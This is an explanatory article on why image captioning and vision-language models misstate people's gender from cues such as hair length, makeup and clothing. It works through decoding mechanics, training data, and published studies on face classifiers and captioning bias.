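# How hair length, clothing and other visual cues lead image captioning models to misstate a person's gender

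## How a captioning model comes to write "man" or "woman"

An image captioning model writes a sentence that describes an image. One use of such models is to tell visually impaired people what the pictures on a web page contain. When a picture contains a person, the model has to choose a word for that person, such as "man", "woman" or a neutral word like "person". Its only information about the person is what the image shows, such as hair, clothes, body and scene, and none of these is enough to determine a person's gender.

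In a hypothetical photograph, a man stands on a pier with his back to the camera and the sea in front of him. His hair reaches his shoulder blades, and he wears a grey raincoat and jeans. If asked, he would say he is a man, but a captioning model writes, "A woman standing on a pier looking at the ocean."

### From pixels to a word

Most current systems combine a vision encoder that turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), a language model that produces text, and a small connector between them (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, 2026). In Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), for example, the encoder cuts an image of 448 by 448 pixels into 1,024 patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector for each. A further step merges every two-by-two block of neighbours, which leaves 256 vectors, each covering 28 by 28 pixels. If the man's hair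 fills an area 56 pixels wide and 84 high, it accounts for roughly six of the 256.

Vo (2026) explains in *From Pixels to Prompts* that the encoder updates each patch's vector using all the others, so every vector ends up with local detail and some information about the whole picture. The six vectors that cover the hair therefore also contain some information about the raincoat and the pier. The hair and raincoat are appearance cues, which are visible features of the person, while the pier is a context cue, a feature of the image outside the person. The design has no separate step for working out the person's gender or for checking whether the picture shows it at all.

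The connector then converts the image vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. From these vectors, any instruction from the user and the words already written, the language model computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary. Muse Glimmer's vocabulary has 202,048 entries, or tokens, which are words and pieces of words. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In symbols, the model computes

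p(tᵢ | image, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

the probability of the next token given the image and all the tokens before it. It picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

Suppose the caption so far consists of the word "A". For the man on the pier, the probabilities of the next word might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| woman | 0.34 |
| man | 0.27 |
| person | 0.22 |
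| other neutral words ("figure", "tourist", "traveller") | 0.14 together |
| everything else | 0.03 |

The simplest way to pick a word, greedy decoding, takes the most probable one, which here is "woman". The neutral words have a combined probability of 0.36, more than "woman" has, but each is less probable than "woman" on its own. The caption doesn't show these probabilities, so a reader would see the same "A woman" if the model had given "woman" 0.98.

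More accurate probabilities would not fix this. If the model assigned the probabilities in the table to each of a hundred photographs of different people from behind, and its 34 to 27 split between "woman" and "man" matched the actual proportions, about 56 of the photographs would show women and 44 would show men. Greedy decoding would still write "woman" for all hundred, misdescribing every man.

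The lead is also fragile. Under softmax, the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores. Probabilities of 0.34 and 0.27 correspond to a difference of about 0.23, while 0.98 and 0.01 correspond to about 4.6. A cap over the hair or a different coat would need to change the scores only slightly to turn this caption from "woman" into "man".

Other ways of choosing words change the pattern of errors but don't eliminate them, because each caption still has one word for the person. Sampling draws the next word at random according to the probabilities, so a hundred runs on the same photograph would yield "woman" about 34 times and "man" about 27 times. Beam search builds several partial sentences in parallel and returns the one with the highest overall probability; Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014) kept twenty in *Show and Tell*. A slightly less probable word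 can therefore end up in the caption if the words that follow it are likely enough.

The rest of the caption builds on whichever gender word the model picks. After "A woman", the word "her" becomes far more likely than "his", so a continuation such as "with her hands in her pockets" repeats the first guess and is not further evidence of the person's gender. The first word can also affect which objects the caption mentions. Bhargava (2019), in *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models*, shows a photograph that a model captioned "a man in a suit and tie standing in a bathroom", although no suit or tie is visible. Bhargava explains that "man" came first and made "suit" a likely continuation.

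### Captioners, dual encoders and instruction-tuned models

The probabilities come from training, and different kinds of model train on different data. Older captioners mostly learned from a single collection of photographs and captions. In *Show and Tell*, the standard example, a convolutional network (an earlier type of image model) compresses the whole picture into one vector. A recurrent network receives that vector once, at the start, and then produces the sentence word by word. Training adjusts both networks to raise the probability of captions that people wrote. The penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the human caption has "woman", the penalty is about 1.08 when the model gave that word a probability of 0.34, and about 0.11 when it gave 0.9.

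Captioning models were usually trained on COCO (Common Objects in Context), a Microsoft dataset of everyday photographs. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) describes how the dataset was made. The collectors searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pairs of objects from 80 categories and for types of scene, then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to describe the photographs. Each of the 82,783 training images has five captions, 413,915 in all. The instructions told workers to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words and to leave out proper names, unimportant details and guesses about the past or future. They did not mention gender, so a worker who saw a long-haired figure from behind had to decide whether to write "woman", "man" or "person".

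Suppose three of the five workers wrote "woman" for the pier photograph, one wrote "man" and one wrote "person". The average penalty on that word is lowest when the model's probabilities match those shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. So the 0.34 in the table is best read as an estimate of how often a caption writer would use "woman" for a picture like this one, and only indirectly as information about the man.

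Dual encoders score how well a given text fits an image, rather than generating text. The best known is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. One encoder turns an image into a vector and another does the same for a text. Training moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs apart. To classify gender with CLIP, someone has to supply candidate texts, such as "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", and take the one with the higher score. CLIP can give a neutral answer only if the candidates include one, such as "a photo of a person", whereas a captioning model chooses among all the words in its vocabulary. *VISOGENDER* (Hall, Abrantes and colleagues, 2023) therefore tests the two kinds of model differently.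 It compares CLIP's scores for two complete sentences, and captioning models' probabilities for "her" and "his" as the next word.

Today's vision-language models combine the two lines. They handle images and text together, and can caption, answer questions or follow instructions. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built an early one, LLaVA, by connecting CLIP's image encoder to a language model. To train it to follow instructions, they had GPT-4 write 158,000 samples of conversation, description and reasoning about COCO images. GPT-4 received only the human captions and a list of objects with their positions, not the images. If a COCO worker had guessed "woman", GPT-4 could not check the guess and could repeat it in the more detailed answers used to train LLaVA.

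More recent models rely less on captions that people wrote for training. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a large set of web images whose accompanying text was rewritten into fuller captions by an earlier Qwen model. Some gendered words in such captions come from the web text, perhaps written by someone who knew the person, and the rewriting model may have added others based on how the picture looks. Someone reading the finished caption can't tell which source a gendered word came from.

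With instruction tuning, the wording of the instruction also affects which word the model chooses, because the instruction is part of the text that the model continues. "Describe this image" leaves "man," "woman" and "person" all possible, while "Is this a man or a woman?" makes "person" very unlikely. Developers can also have the model avoid gendered words, but this has drawbacks for people who rely on descriptions.

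Some new models have no separate vision encoder. Harwath and colleagues examine two of them, Google's Gemma-4 12B and Thinking Machines' Inkling, which pass lightly processed patches of pixels straight to the language model. In these models, "woman", "man" and "person" are still competing candidates for the next word. A face classifier works differently. It takes a picture of a face and returns a label such as "male" or "female", so it doesn't work for a man with his back to the camera.

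### What a photograph can show

Whether the caption on the pier is wrong depends on what "woman" is supposed to report. Four things are easy to run together here.

| | What it is | What the pier photograph shows of it | When "woman" is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | A classification by bodily traits such as chromosomes and reproductive anatomy | Indirect hints at most, such as height and build | When the person's sex is not female |
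| Gender identity | The person's own sense of their gender | Nothing | When the person does not identify as a woman |
| Gender presentation | How hair, clothes, makeup and manner appear to others | Part of it: hair and coat, but no face | When others would not take the appearance for a woman's |
| Perceived gender label | The gender that human annotators assign to the person in the image | Nothing; the label is a record in the dataset | When the annotators chose a different label |

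The only aspect of gender a picture shows is presentation, and viewers may interpret it differently. Long hair with a plain raincoat may look feminine to one viewer and neither feminine nor masculine to another. The third standard is inconclusive for such a person.

Most benchmarks use the fourth standard because their builders have only photographs and no contact with the people shown. Hall and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their labels may differ from how the subjects identify. In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) take their labels from COCO captions and stress that these capture outward appearance, not biological sex or gender identity.

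A caption can be correct by one standard and wrong by the other. Suppose annotators see the same image as the model, a long-haired man from behind, and label him "woman". A caption that calls him a woman matches the perceived gender label, so a benchmark scores it as correct, though it contradicts what the man would say about himself. If annotators label a transgender woman "man", a caption that calls her a woman is scored as an error. A non-binary person may consider both words wrong, and a dataset with only those two labels cannot record that. The term misassignment, for a gendered description that contradicts the reference, is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether the reference is an annotator's label or the person's own statement.

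### Kinds of error

The most obvious error is getting the gender wrong. Bhargava gives the example of a photograph of a woman riding a bike with a dog on the back, which the model captioned "a man riding a bike with a dog on the back". Bhargava judged the rider's gender from the picture herself, and finds the rider easy to recognise as a woman.

Sometimes the model writes "man" or "woman" when nothing in the image supports either word. It captioned another of Bhargava's photographs "a man riding a horse on a dirt road", although the rider could be a man or a woman. The caption may be true, but it is still at fault because it presents the rider's gender as visible when the picture does not show it. Comparing the caption with a label of "man" would not reveal this fault.

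A captioning model can also choose the right word for the wrong reason. Burns and colleagues use heat maps to estimate how much each region of an image contributed to a particular word. In one example, an ordinary captioning model gets the person's gender right, but the regions that contributed most to the word lie outside the person. Such a model may do well as long as the surroundings are typical, but if it writes "man" for everyone on a snowboard, it will mislabel any woman on one.

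When a picture shows a man and a woman, a caption can mention both but confuse which is which. Bhargava gives the example of a photo of a woman at the front of a motorcycle and a man behind her, captioned "a man on a motorcycle with a woman on the back". This caption would pass a check that only tests whether it mentions a man and a woman. Neutral words such as "person" are hard to score for a different reason. They never state the wrong gender, so whether they count as a success, a failure or neither depends on the scoring rule.

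The pier caption fits under more than one of these headings. It gives the wrong gender, according to the man himself. It is also a guess that the photograph doesn't support, and "A man standing on a pier" would have been a guess too.

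## Hair length as evidence of gender

Long hair is more common among women than men in most places, so a model that treats it as a sign of a woman is using real evidence. The reliability of that evidence depends on how common long hair is among the women and men in the pictures, and on what share of the people pictured are women.

### What hair alone can tell

Suppose that 70% of women and 5% of men have long hair, and that one in three people in a collection of photographs is a woman (all three numbers are invented). A sample of 300 people would then look like this:

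| | Long hair | Short hair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Men | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Total | 80 | 220 | 300 |

Of the 80 people with long hair, 70 are women, so a long-haired person is a woman with probability 87.5%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

P(woman | long hair) = (0.70 × 1/3) / (0.70 × 1/3 + 0.05 × 2/3) = 0.875

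A model that used only hair length would write "woman" for the 80 long-haired people and "man" for the other 220, and it would be right about 260 of the 300, or 87%. A model that wrote "man" for everybody would be right about only 200, so training would push a model towards the hair rule.

But all 40 errors are on long-haired men and short-haired women. The model's accuracy for both groups is zero, despite being 87% overall. An average over all men would also understate the problem for long-haired men, since the rule fails for only 5% of men, compared with 30% of women.

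The calculation is easier to adapt when written as odds. In this example, long hair is 14 times as common among women as among men (0.70 divided by 0.05). Before anyone looks at the hair, the odds that a person is a woman are 1 to 2. Multiplying these odds by 14 gives 7 to 1, or 87.5% again. If half the people were women, the odds for someone with long hair would be 14 to 1, or 93%. If only one in twenty were a woman, they would be 14 to 19, and "man" would be the better guess even with long hair. A model that learned its rule from one set of pictures can therefore rely too heavily on hair in another.

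Other cues can be combined with hair length by the same multiplication, as long as they are unrelated to hair length among women and among men. Suppose the long-haired person turns round and has a full beard, and that 30% of men and 0.1% of women have one (these figures are also invented). The odds that the person is a woman fall from 7 to 1 to about 1 to 43, a probability of roughly 2%. A model that weighed both cues properly would make few mistakes about bearded men with long hair. The man on the pier has his back to the camera, so a beard would not be visible.

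Hair doesn't divide neatly into long and short, and the proportions of each differ between groups. In *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) measured how much of a cropped face image hair fills in MORPH, a dataset of mugshot-style photographs. The figures for men peak at zero, for bald heads, and again below 20%. Those for white women cluster around 40 to 50%, while those for Black women are spread from 10 to 50%. This measures visible hair rather than length, since hair tied back fills little of the crop, and the paper is about matching photographs of the same person, not guessing gender. Still, the results suggest that a single cut-off between "male" and "female" hair would misclassify more Black women than white women.

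### How people use hair

Captioning models learn gendered words largely from people, who also use hair as a cue. Macrae and Martin (2007), in *A boy primed Sue*, found that hair alone can bring to mind a sex category and the stereotypes that go with it. Rule and colleagues (2014), in *On the interactive influence of facial appearance and explicit knowledge*, report that viewers in that study assigned long-haired men and short-haired women to the wrong sex after 25 milliseconds but to the correct one after 200 milliseconds. Hair seems to dominate viewers' first impression, which they then correct using the face.

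In a related experiment, *A face with a cue* (2007) tested both quick reactions to faces and deliberate judgments of sex. It measured the quick reactions with priming, in which seeing one thing speeds up the response to something related. Faces with a hairstyle primed the matching sex category even when they were blurry, while faces without one did not prime it at all. When asked to identify a person's sex, however, people could mostly do so without seeing the hair.

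Studies disagree about how well people can tell gender from the face alone. In *Sex Categorization of Faces*, participants correctly categorized 97% of adult faces that had no gender-stereotypical cues and 71% of children's faces. *Caring or daring?*, however, describes facial information as often insufficient and hairstyle as the best single cue, and adds that viewers tend to mistake women for men when hairstyle, jewellery and clothing are missing. *Male or Female?* describes this "male bias" as a frequent finding. The choice of photographs may explain part of the disagreement. It seems undisputed that hair makes the task easier. *Face masks affect emotion categorisation, age estimation, recognition, and gender classification* used faces without hair because distinctive hairstyles would have pushed scores close to the maximum.

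The workers who captioned COCO had far longer than 200 milliseconds to look at each image, so most of them probably wrote "man" when a long-haired man faced the camera. When a figure was small, blurred or turned away, they could see little or none of the face to correct their first impression, so human captions of these figures are the most likely to contain guesses based on hair. This is an inference, because none of these psychology experiments asked people to write captions.

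### IBM's classifier and the parliamentarians

The first detailed figures on hair length and automatic gender labels date from 2018, the year Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported that three commercial face classifiers made many more mistakes on dark-skinned women than on any other group. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) looked for the cause in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*. Most of them worked at IBM, whose Watson service offered a gender classifier.

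In one study, researchers collected photographs of 1,204 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and sorted them by hand into dark-skinned and light-skinned. IBM's Watson scored each face from 0 to 1 for how likely the person was to be male. It was right about more than 99% of the men in both groups and 98.5% of the light-skinned women, but only 82.5% of the dark-skinned women.

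Skin colour was the obvious suspect, so the researchers recoloured the skin and left the rest of the picture alone. Watson's scores hardly moved. Of the 212 dark-skinned women, lightening the skin corrected the label for five with one recolouring method and for nine with another. The researchers then noticed that most of the dark-skinned women whom Watson labelled male had short hair. They marked every woman in the set as short-haired or long-haired and compared Watson's accuracy:

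| | Dark-skinned women | Light-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Short hair | 75% | 90% |
| Long hair | 92% | 99.5% |
| Share with short hair | 72% | 46% |

Among dark-skinned women, Watson's accuracy was 17 percentage points lower for those with short hair than for those with long hair. Among light-skinned women, the gap was 9.5 points. But Watson correctly identified the gender of three quarters of the short-haired dark-skinned women, so it cannot have relied on hair length alone.

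The published accuracy figures are not fully consistent. Weighting the accuracy for each hair length by its share of the women gives 79.8% for dark-skinned women, but the reported overall figure is 82.5%. Muthukumar and colleagues also count 33 errors among these 212 women, 29 of them on women with short hair, and that total would mean an accuracy of 84.4%. For light-skinned women, the same weighting gives 95.1%, but the reported figure is 98.5%. Accuracy is lower for short-haired women in every version, but the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

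Every man in the set had short hair, so the study provides no evidence about long-haired men. Watson's 99% figure for men applies only to short-haired men in official portraits.

Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that hair length does not drive the unequal accuracy. This holds up fairly well for the gap between dark-skinned and light-skinned women, even on the figures in their own table. If the dark-skinned women had worn short hair only as often as the light-skinned women did, and accuracy at each length had stayed the same, their overall accuracy would have risen from 79.8% to 84.2%. By these figures, the difference in hair length explains about 4 of the 15 points between the two groups of women.

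Their own evidence for the conclusion came from faces cropped so tightly that no hair was left. Watson's public interface didn't allow this restriction, so they trained new classifiers on numerical features of the cropped faces. With features from IBM's own system, accuracy was 66.3% for dark-skinned women, 80.6% for light-skinned women and above 91% for both groups of men. Features from a network trained on a different dataset gave better results overall, but again did worst on dark-skinned women. These classifiers had no hair to use, so something else must be able to produce the gap.

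The test can't show that Watson ignored hair when it had the whole picture. A classifier that never sees hair has to rely on the face, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how a different classifier works when it sees both. The table of hair lengths suggests that Watson did respond to hair, or to something that goes with it. The short-haired women may also have been older, for example, or have worn less makeup. Separating these possibilities would require changing the hair while keeping the face the same. The team considered this but decided that the image-editing tools of 2018 did not produce convincing enough results.

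### Lipstick and other makeup

After setting aside skin and hair, Muthukumar and colleagues asked which parts of a face were enough to produce each label. They could not inspect Watson's inner workings, so they trained their own simple network on 162,768 photographs from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. An algorithm then searched each parliamentarian's image for the smallest part that would get the same label by itself.

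For women, the remaining parts were mainly the lips, eyes and cheeks, and the lips often looked pink or red. For men, they were the nose and forehead. The researchers concluded that lip and eye makeup strongly predicted a "female" label. They suggested that the celebrity photographs were responsible, since celebrities wear more makeup in pictures than most people do. The evidence is indirect because the researchers examined the surviving patches rather than testing the effect of adding or removing makeup. The network was also weaker than Watson, correctly classifying only 70.5% of dark-skinned women.

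Later work supports both parts of this account. Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, found that makeup plays a much larger role in a collection of celebrity pictures from the web than in mugshots. Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022), in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, trained gender classifiers on CelebA and split the test pictures into four groups by gender and whether the person wore lipstick. Accuracy averaged 86.6% across the groups but was 53.9% in the worst one, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

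For a captioning model, makeup would matter mostly in pictures where the face is large and clear, while hair can be visible from any side and from farther away. Hair can also outweigh makeup, at least in the one direct comparison here. In *Explainability Requires Interactivity*, Kirchler, Graf and colleagues (2021) edited two faces by hand and observed how a gender classifier trained on the FairFace dataset responded. Shortening the hair on one face produced a moderately confident "male", and adding makeup as well did not reverse it. Removing most of the facial hair from the same face produced "female". On the other face, longer hair moved the score towards "female", while makeup combined with brighter lighting moved it slightly towards "male". Two faces are too few to establish a general rule, but they show a classifier reacting to hair on an otherwise similar face.

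### Changing the hair on generated faces

*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) reports this kind of experiment on thousands of faces, which were generated from scratch to avoid the problem of editing photographs.

They used StyleGAN2, an image generator that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face, to make 5,000 faces. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk to rate each face for hair length, gender, skin tone, age, facial hair, makeup, smiling and how fake it looked. From these ratings they fitted a simple model for each feature, which gave them a direction for that feature in the generator's space of numbers. Moving a face along the hair direction lengthens or shortens its hair.

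At first, moving along one direction also changed other attributes. Shortening a person's hair, for example, made the face more masculine, presumably because short hair and masculine faces tend to appear together in the generator's training photographs. The researchers adjusted the directions mathematically so that moving along one should leave the other attributes unchanged. They then made 1,000 sets of eight faces, with one face for each combination of two skin tones, two hair lengths and two genders. Within each set, they kept the rest of the face as constant as the generator allowed.

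The researchers used new human ratings of all 8,000 images as the correct labels, because the generator did not always produce what they intended. In one case, they tried to generate a woman, but the raters saw a man. They discarded images that looked fake, images of children and teenagers, and images that raters found ambiguous in gender, skin tone or hair length, which left 5,335. They tested two gender classifiers of their own on these images, one trained on CelebA and the other on FairFace, a dataset designed to be more balanced.

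Both classifiers made more mistakes on women with shorter hair, but hair length hardly mattered for men. Skin tone made no consistent difference once hair length and gender were the same. The researchers believe that earlier tests on photographs of parliamentarians did not separate the effects of skin tone and hair length, since the dark-skinned women in those photographs more often had short hair.

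To separate the influences further, the team fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the chance of an error from all the rated features at once:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₇x₁₇

Here p is the probability that the classifier gets the face wrong. Each x is 1 if the face has a certain feature, such as short hair or a beard, and 0 otherwise. Each β is the change in the log odds of an error when that feature is present and the others stay the same. A β of 0.7 would roughly double the odds. The paper plots the coefficients without listing their values. Facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age all had significant effects, and skin tone had a negligible one.

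The regression provides limited evidence about long-haired men because it estimates the effect of hair length on errors for men and women together. Suppose longer hair cut the error rate for women from 20% to 10% and raised it for men from 2% to 4% (invented numbers). Because most of the errors are on women, the regression would show longer hair reducing errors, even though the error rate for men doubled. The separate error rates for men are better evidence, but they have problems too.

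The main complication is that when Balakrishnan and colleagues lengthened a man's hair, the generator often gave him facial hair as well. They name this as a likely reason why longer hair did not lead to more mistakes. As in the Bayes example, a beard can cancel the evidence from long hair. The hair settings also ran only from short to medium, so the experiment barely tested hair as long as that of the man on the pier.

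The human ratings may also have hidden part of the effect, because raters saw the hair along with the face. If longer hair led both the raters and the classifier to label a face intended as male as female, the classifier's answer counted as correct. If it only made the raters unsure, the researchers discarded the image. Faces whose perceived gender could depend on hair were therefore the most likely to change category or be discarded. So the finding that hair hardly mattered for men applies to men whom people still clearly recognised as men, with medium-length hair and often a beard.

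Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend adding more long-haired men and short-haired women of all races to the training images.

Real photographs also support the result for women. Li and colleagues built a second network to search for weaknesses in a gender classifier without being told what to look for. It takes pictures of people with the same gender label and tries to split them into two groups so that the classifier's confidence differs as much as possible between them. On CelebA, one split followed the amount of visible hair. The women in the examples all had long hair, but the classifier was less confident that they were women in pictures where the pose, the hairstyle or an object hid much of it. A classifier may therefore respond to how much hair a picture shows rather than how long the hair is.

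*Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier* (2021) used a similar automatic search on generated faces and found a feature it calls "bald or hair length". Varying this feature made women's hair longer or shorter but changed men from bald to not bald, so the test again hardly covered long hair on men. The search also failed to separate the feature fully from beards.

### From face classifiers to captions

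Apart from the experiments on people, all the error rates and confidence scores above come from face classifiers, so they don't directly show whether long hair leads a captioning model to call a man a woman. As of late 2026, no published study appears to have changed only the length of a man's hair and counted how often a captioning or vision-language model then writes "woman".

*Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether hair type and hair colour changed the pattern of models' answers when they were asked, for example, whether a photograph contained a male or a female nurse. It did not test hair length. In LLaVA-1.5, hair type had an effect of only 0.03 on the study's measure, compared with −0.21 for hair colour and 0.37 for gender. The small figure for hair type isn't evidence that length doesn't matter, because they are different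 features and length is probably much more strongly associated with gender.

*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) changed the apparent gender of a face and kept the rest of the photograph fixed, but its editing instructions allowed the hairstyle to change if the new face would otherwise look wrong, so any effect of hair is mixed with that of the face. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) lengthened and shortened hair in 160 celebrity photographs, but used the edited images to test image classifiers. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) tested vision-language models on people whose gender was not visible, but the appearance cue they varied was clothing colour.

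Some evidence suggests the effect could carry over. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) breaks CLIP's image vectors down into recognisable concepts and compares them with the output of a gender classifier built on CLIP. The concepts "bearded" and "blondes" were significantly associated with the predicted gender. Hair length was not among the concepts reported, but the result shows that CLIP's vectors contain information about hair that a later component, such as the language model in LLaVA, could use to predict gender.

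It is hard to guess from the classifier results how large the effect would be in captions. A captioning model can write "person", so some of the errors would become neutral captions. It can also use the clothes and surroundings, which may support or contradict the impression from the hair. But the classifier experiments all used pictures with visible faces. In a photograph taken from behind, the face can't correct the impression, so hair could matter more than it did in any of those tests.

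The closest example comes from *When Gender is Hard to See* (2025), which describes a system that recognises gender from hairstyle, clothing, shoes and accessories in pictures taken from 10 to 120 metres away. When the camera was directly overhead at about 80 metres or higher, dark hair could merge with a dark top, and the predicted gender flipped.

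## Clothing, and what models guess when gender cannot be seen

Clothes cover more of a person than hair does, and they remain visible when the face is hidden. In most Western photographs, a dress is strong evidence of the wearer's likely gender, but a raincoat is almost no help. A model's description of the person in the raincoat depends on its default, the word it tends to use when a picture has few clues to gender.

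### Fashion photographs

In *Revealing Gender Bias in Language Models through Fashion Image Captioning*, Villalba-Osés, Muñoz-García and Consuegra-Ayala (2025) selected 50 photographs from a public fashion dataset, 25 from its "men" category and 25 from its "women" category. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok in Spanish to describe the person in each photograph. Each system described every photograph twice, in a new chat each time, producing 300 captions.

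Two annotators recorded each person's gender according to the dataset and the gender stated in each caption. They also recorded whether the person's appearance fitted a male stereotype, a female one or neither, and which features, such as clothes, hair or shoes, gave that impression. A third annotator settled disagreements. The person's appearance matched the dataset's label in 43 photographs, contradicted it in four (three men and one woman) and was neutral in the remaining three.

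The researchers merged the two captions for each photograph into one result, in which a stated gender took priority over a neutral caption:

| | Matches the label | Contradicts the label | No gender stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| Copilot | 44% | 6% | 50% |
| Grok | 90% | 0% | 10% |

GPT-4o and Grok stated a gender for 90% of the photographs without being asked to. Copilot stated one for 50%, but the table understates how much it differed from the other two. When the researchers asked it to describe "the person", it consistently left gender out, so they changed its prompt to "the man or woman". The change also makes its error rate hard to compare with the others. Copilot was wrong about three of the 25 people whose gender it stated, GPT-4o about one of 45 and Grok about none of 45, but Copilot might have left gender out for those three under the original prompt.

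Conflicting cues mostly produced neutral captions. Each system left gender out for three of the four people whose appearance contradicted their label, while GPT-4o and Grok did so for only two of the 43 whose appearance matched it. A likely reason is that when the clothes suggest "woman" and the face suggests "man", the probability is split between those words, so "person" can become the most probable word.

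GPT-4o's only error was calling a woman in masculine clothes and shoes a man. The annotators had not marked her hair as masculine, but they had marked the hair of six other women that way. GPT-4o and Grok each identified five of those six as women and stated no gender for the sixth. At least five of the six looked feminine overall, so other cues probably outweighed the hair. Only one man had hair that the annotators considered feminine. GPT-4o and Grok called him a man and Copilot called him a woman, but one case is not enough to draw conclusions about long-haired men.

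The models also sometimes stated a gender in only one of their two captions for the same photograph. The published percentages imply that this happened with three photographs for GPT-4o, six for Copilot and one for Grok.

### People without visible faces

The fashion photographs mostly showed people whose gender presentation was clear. Models tend to treat men and women fairly evenly in such pictures. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) found that six models' error rates on COCO photographs of single people differed by less than two percentage points between images labelled male and female. Marin-Llobet and colleagues, by contrast, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate pictures of faceless or obscured people at work in 15 occupations, with 60 pictures per occupation. A human annotator checked every picture and discarded any with visible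 signs of gender.

They then gave the pictures to four openly available models: Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL2.5. One open-ended prompt was "Describe what this person is doing". The two Qwen models and InternVL almost never mentioned a gender. LLaVA did so more often, and the gender was usually male. It described 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners as male.

The other was a forced-choice prompt, which leaves no neutral option: "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" The model had to answer in one word. The table gives the percentage of "male" answers for 11 of the 15 occupations, next to the share of women among US workers in each:

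| Occupation | Women in US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pilot | 7% | 63 | 58 | 88 | 88 |
| Scientist | 49% | 88 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Florist | 66% | 85 | 83 | 88 | 82 |
| Librarian | 85% | 63 | 52 | 78 | 77 |
| Maid or cleaner | 86% | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Nurse | 87% | 33 | 35 | 58 | 47 |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88 | 88 | 97 | 92 |
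| Babysitter | 93% | 72 | 72 | 97 | 83 |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40 | 47 | 73 | 53 |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12 | 20 | 40 | 12 |

The pictures show no real people, so no single answer is a misassignment, but the overall pattern is far from what occupation alone would justify. More than nine in ten US hairdressers are women, yet the models answered "male" for 88 to 97% of the hairdressers pictured. Makeup artists were the only occupation that all four models labeled mostly female. No occupation with mostly male workers got mostly "female" answers.

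Occupation clearly affects the guess, but it can't be the whole explanation. Qwen2-VL answered "female" for 37% of the pilots and only 12% of the hairdressers, the reverse of what occupational stereotypes would predict. Something else in the pictures, such as build, posture or the cut of a uniform, must also have influenced the guess.

The screening may have favoured figures that look male. Long hair, makeup and skirts are obvious signs of gender, so an annotator would remove figures that had them. Short hair and plain trousers are easier to overlook. With the invented figures used earlier for hair (30% of women and 95% of men have short hair), short hair alone would cut the odds that someone is a woman to about a third. For hairdressers, the odds would fall from about 11.5 to 1 to about 3.6 to 1. Those odds still favour "female", so this effect could explain only part of the result. The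 study doesn't report how people answered the same question about the same pictures, which would show how ambiguous the figures are.

It is also unclear how much forced-choice answers reveal about ordinary captions. When LLaVA described the hairdressers freely, it called 27% of them women and 8% men. When it had to choose, it called 97% of the same figures men. The forced choice reversed the direction of the model's guesses, so it did more than add guesses where the free descriptions had none. The order of the options may contribute, since the prompt always named "male" first. The open-ended prompt was also slanted toward neutral replies, because it asked about an activity and already contained the word "person". Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe the forced choice as a controlled probe, not a picture of normal use.

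The team also used real photographs of construction workers and nurses to check whether the generated pictures were responsible for the results. This check covered only one model, Qwen2-VL, with ten images per condition, and some of the "nurses" were doctors. The researchers compared the gender score described below, layer by layer, for real and generated images. The correlation between the two curves was 0.90 for construction workers and 0.64 for nurses, and the figure for nurses was not statistically significant. The published p-values fit correlations over seven points, presumably seven layers. The correlations show only that the curves rise and fall together, not that the model treats real and generated people alike.

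All four models have 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and date from 2024 and early 2025, so their percentages are poor estimates of how the much stronger systems of late 2026 behave.

### A score for gender associations inside the model

The forced-choice answers show only the model's final output. To examine the processing before it, Marin-Llobet and colleagues devised the Latent Association Leaning Score (LALS), which measures how close the model's internal representation of an image patch is to female or male words.

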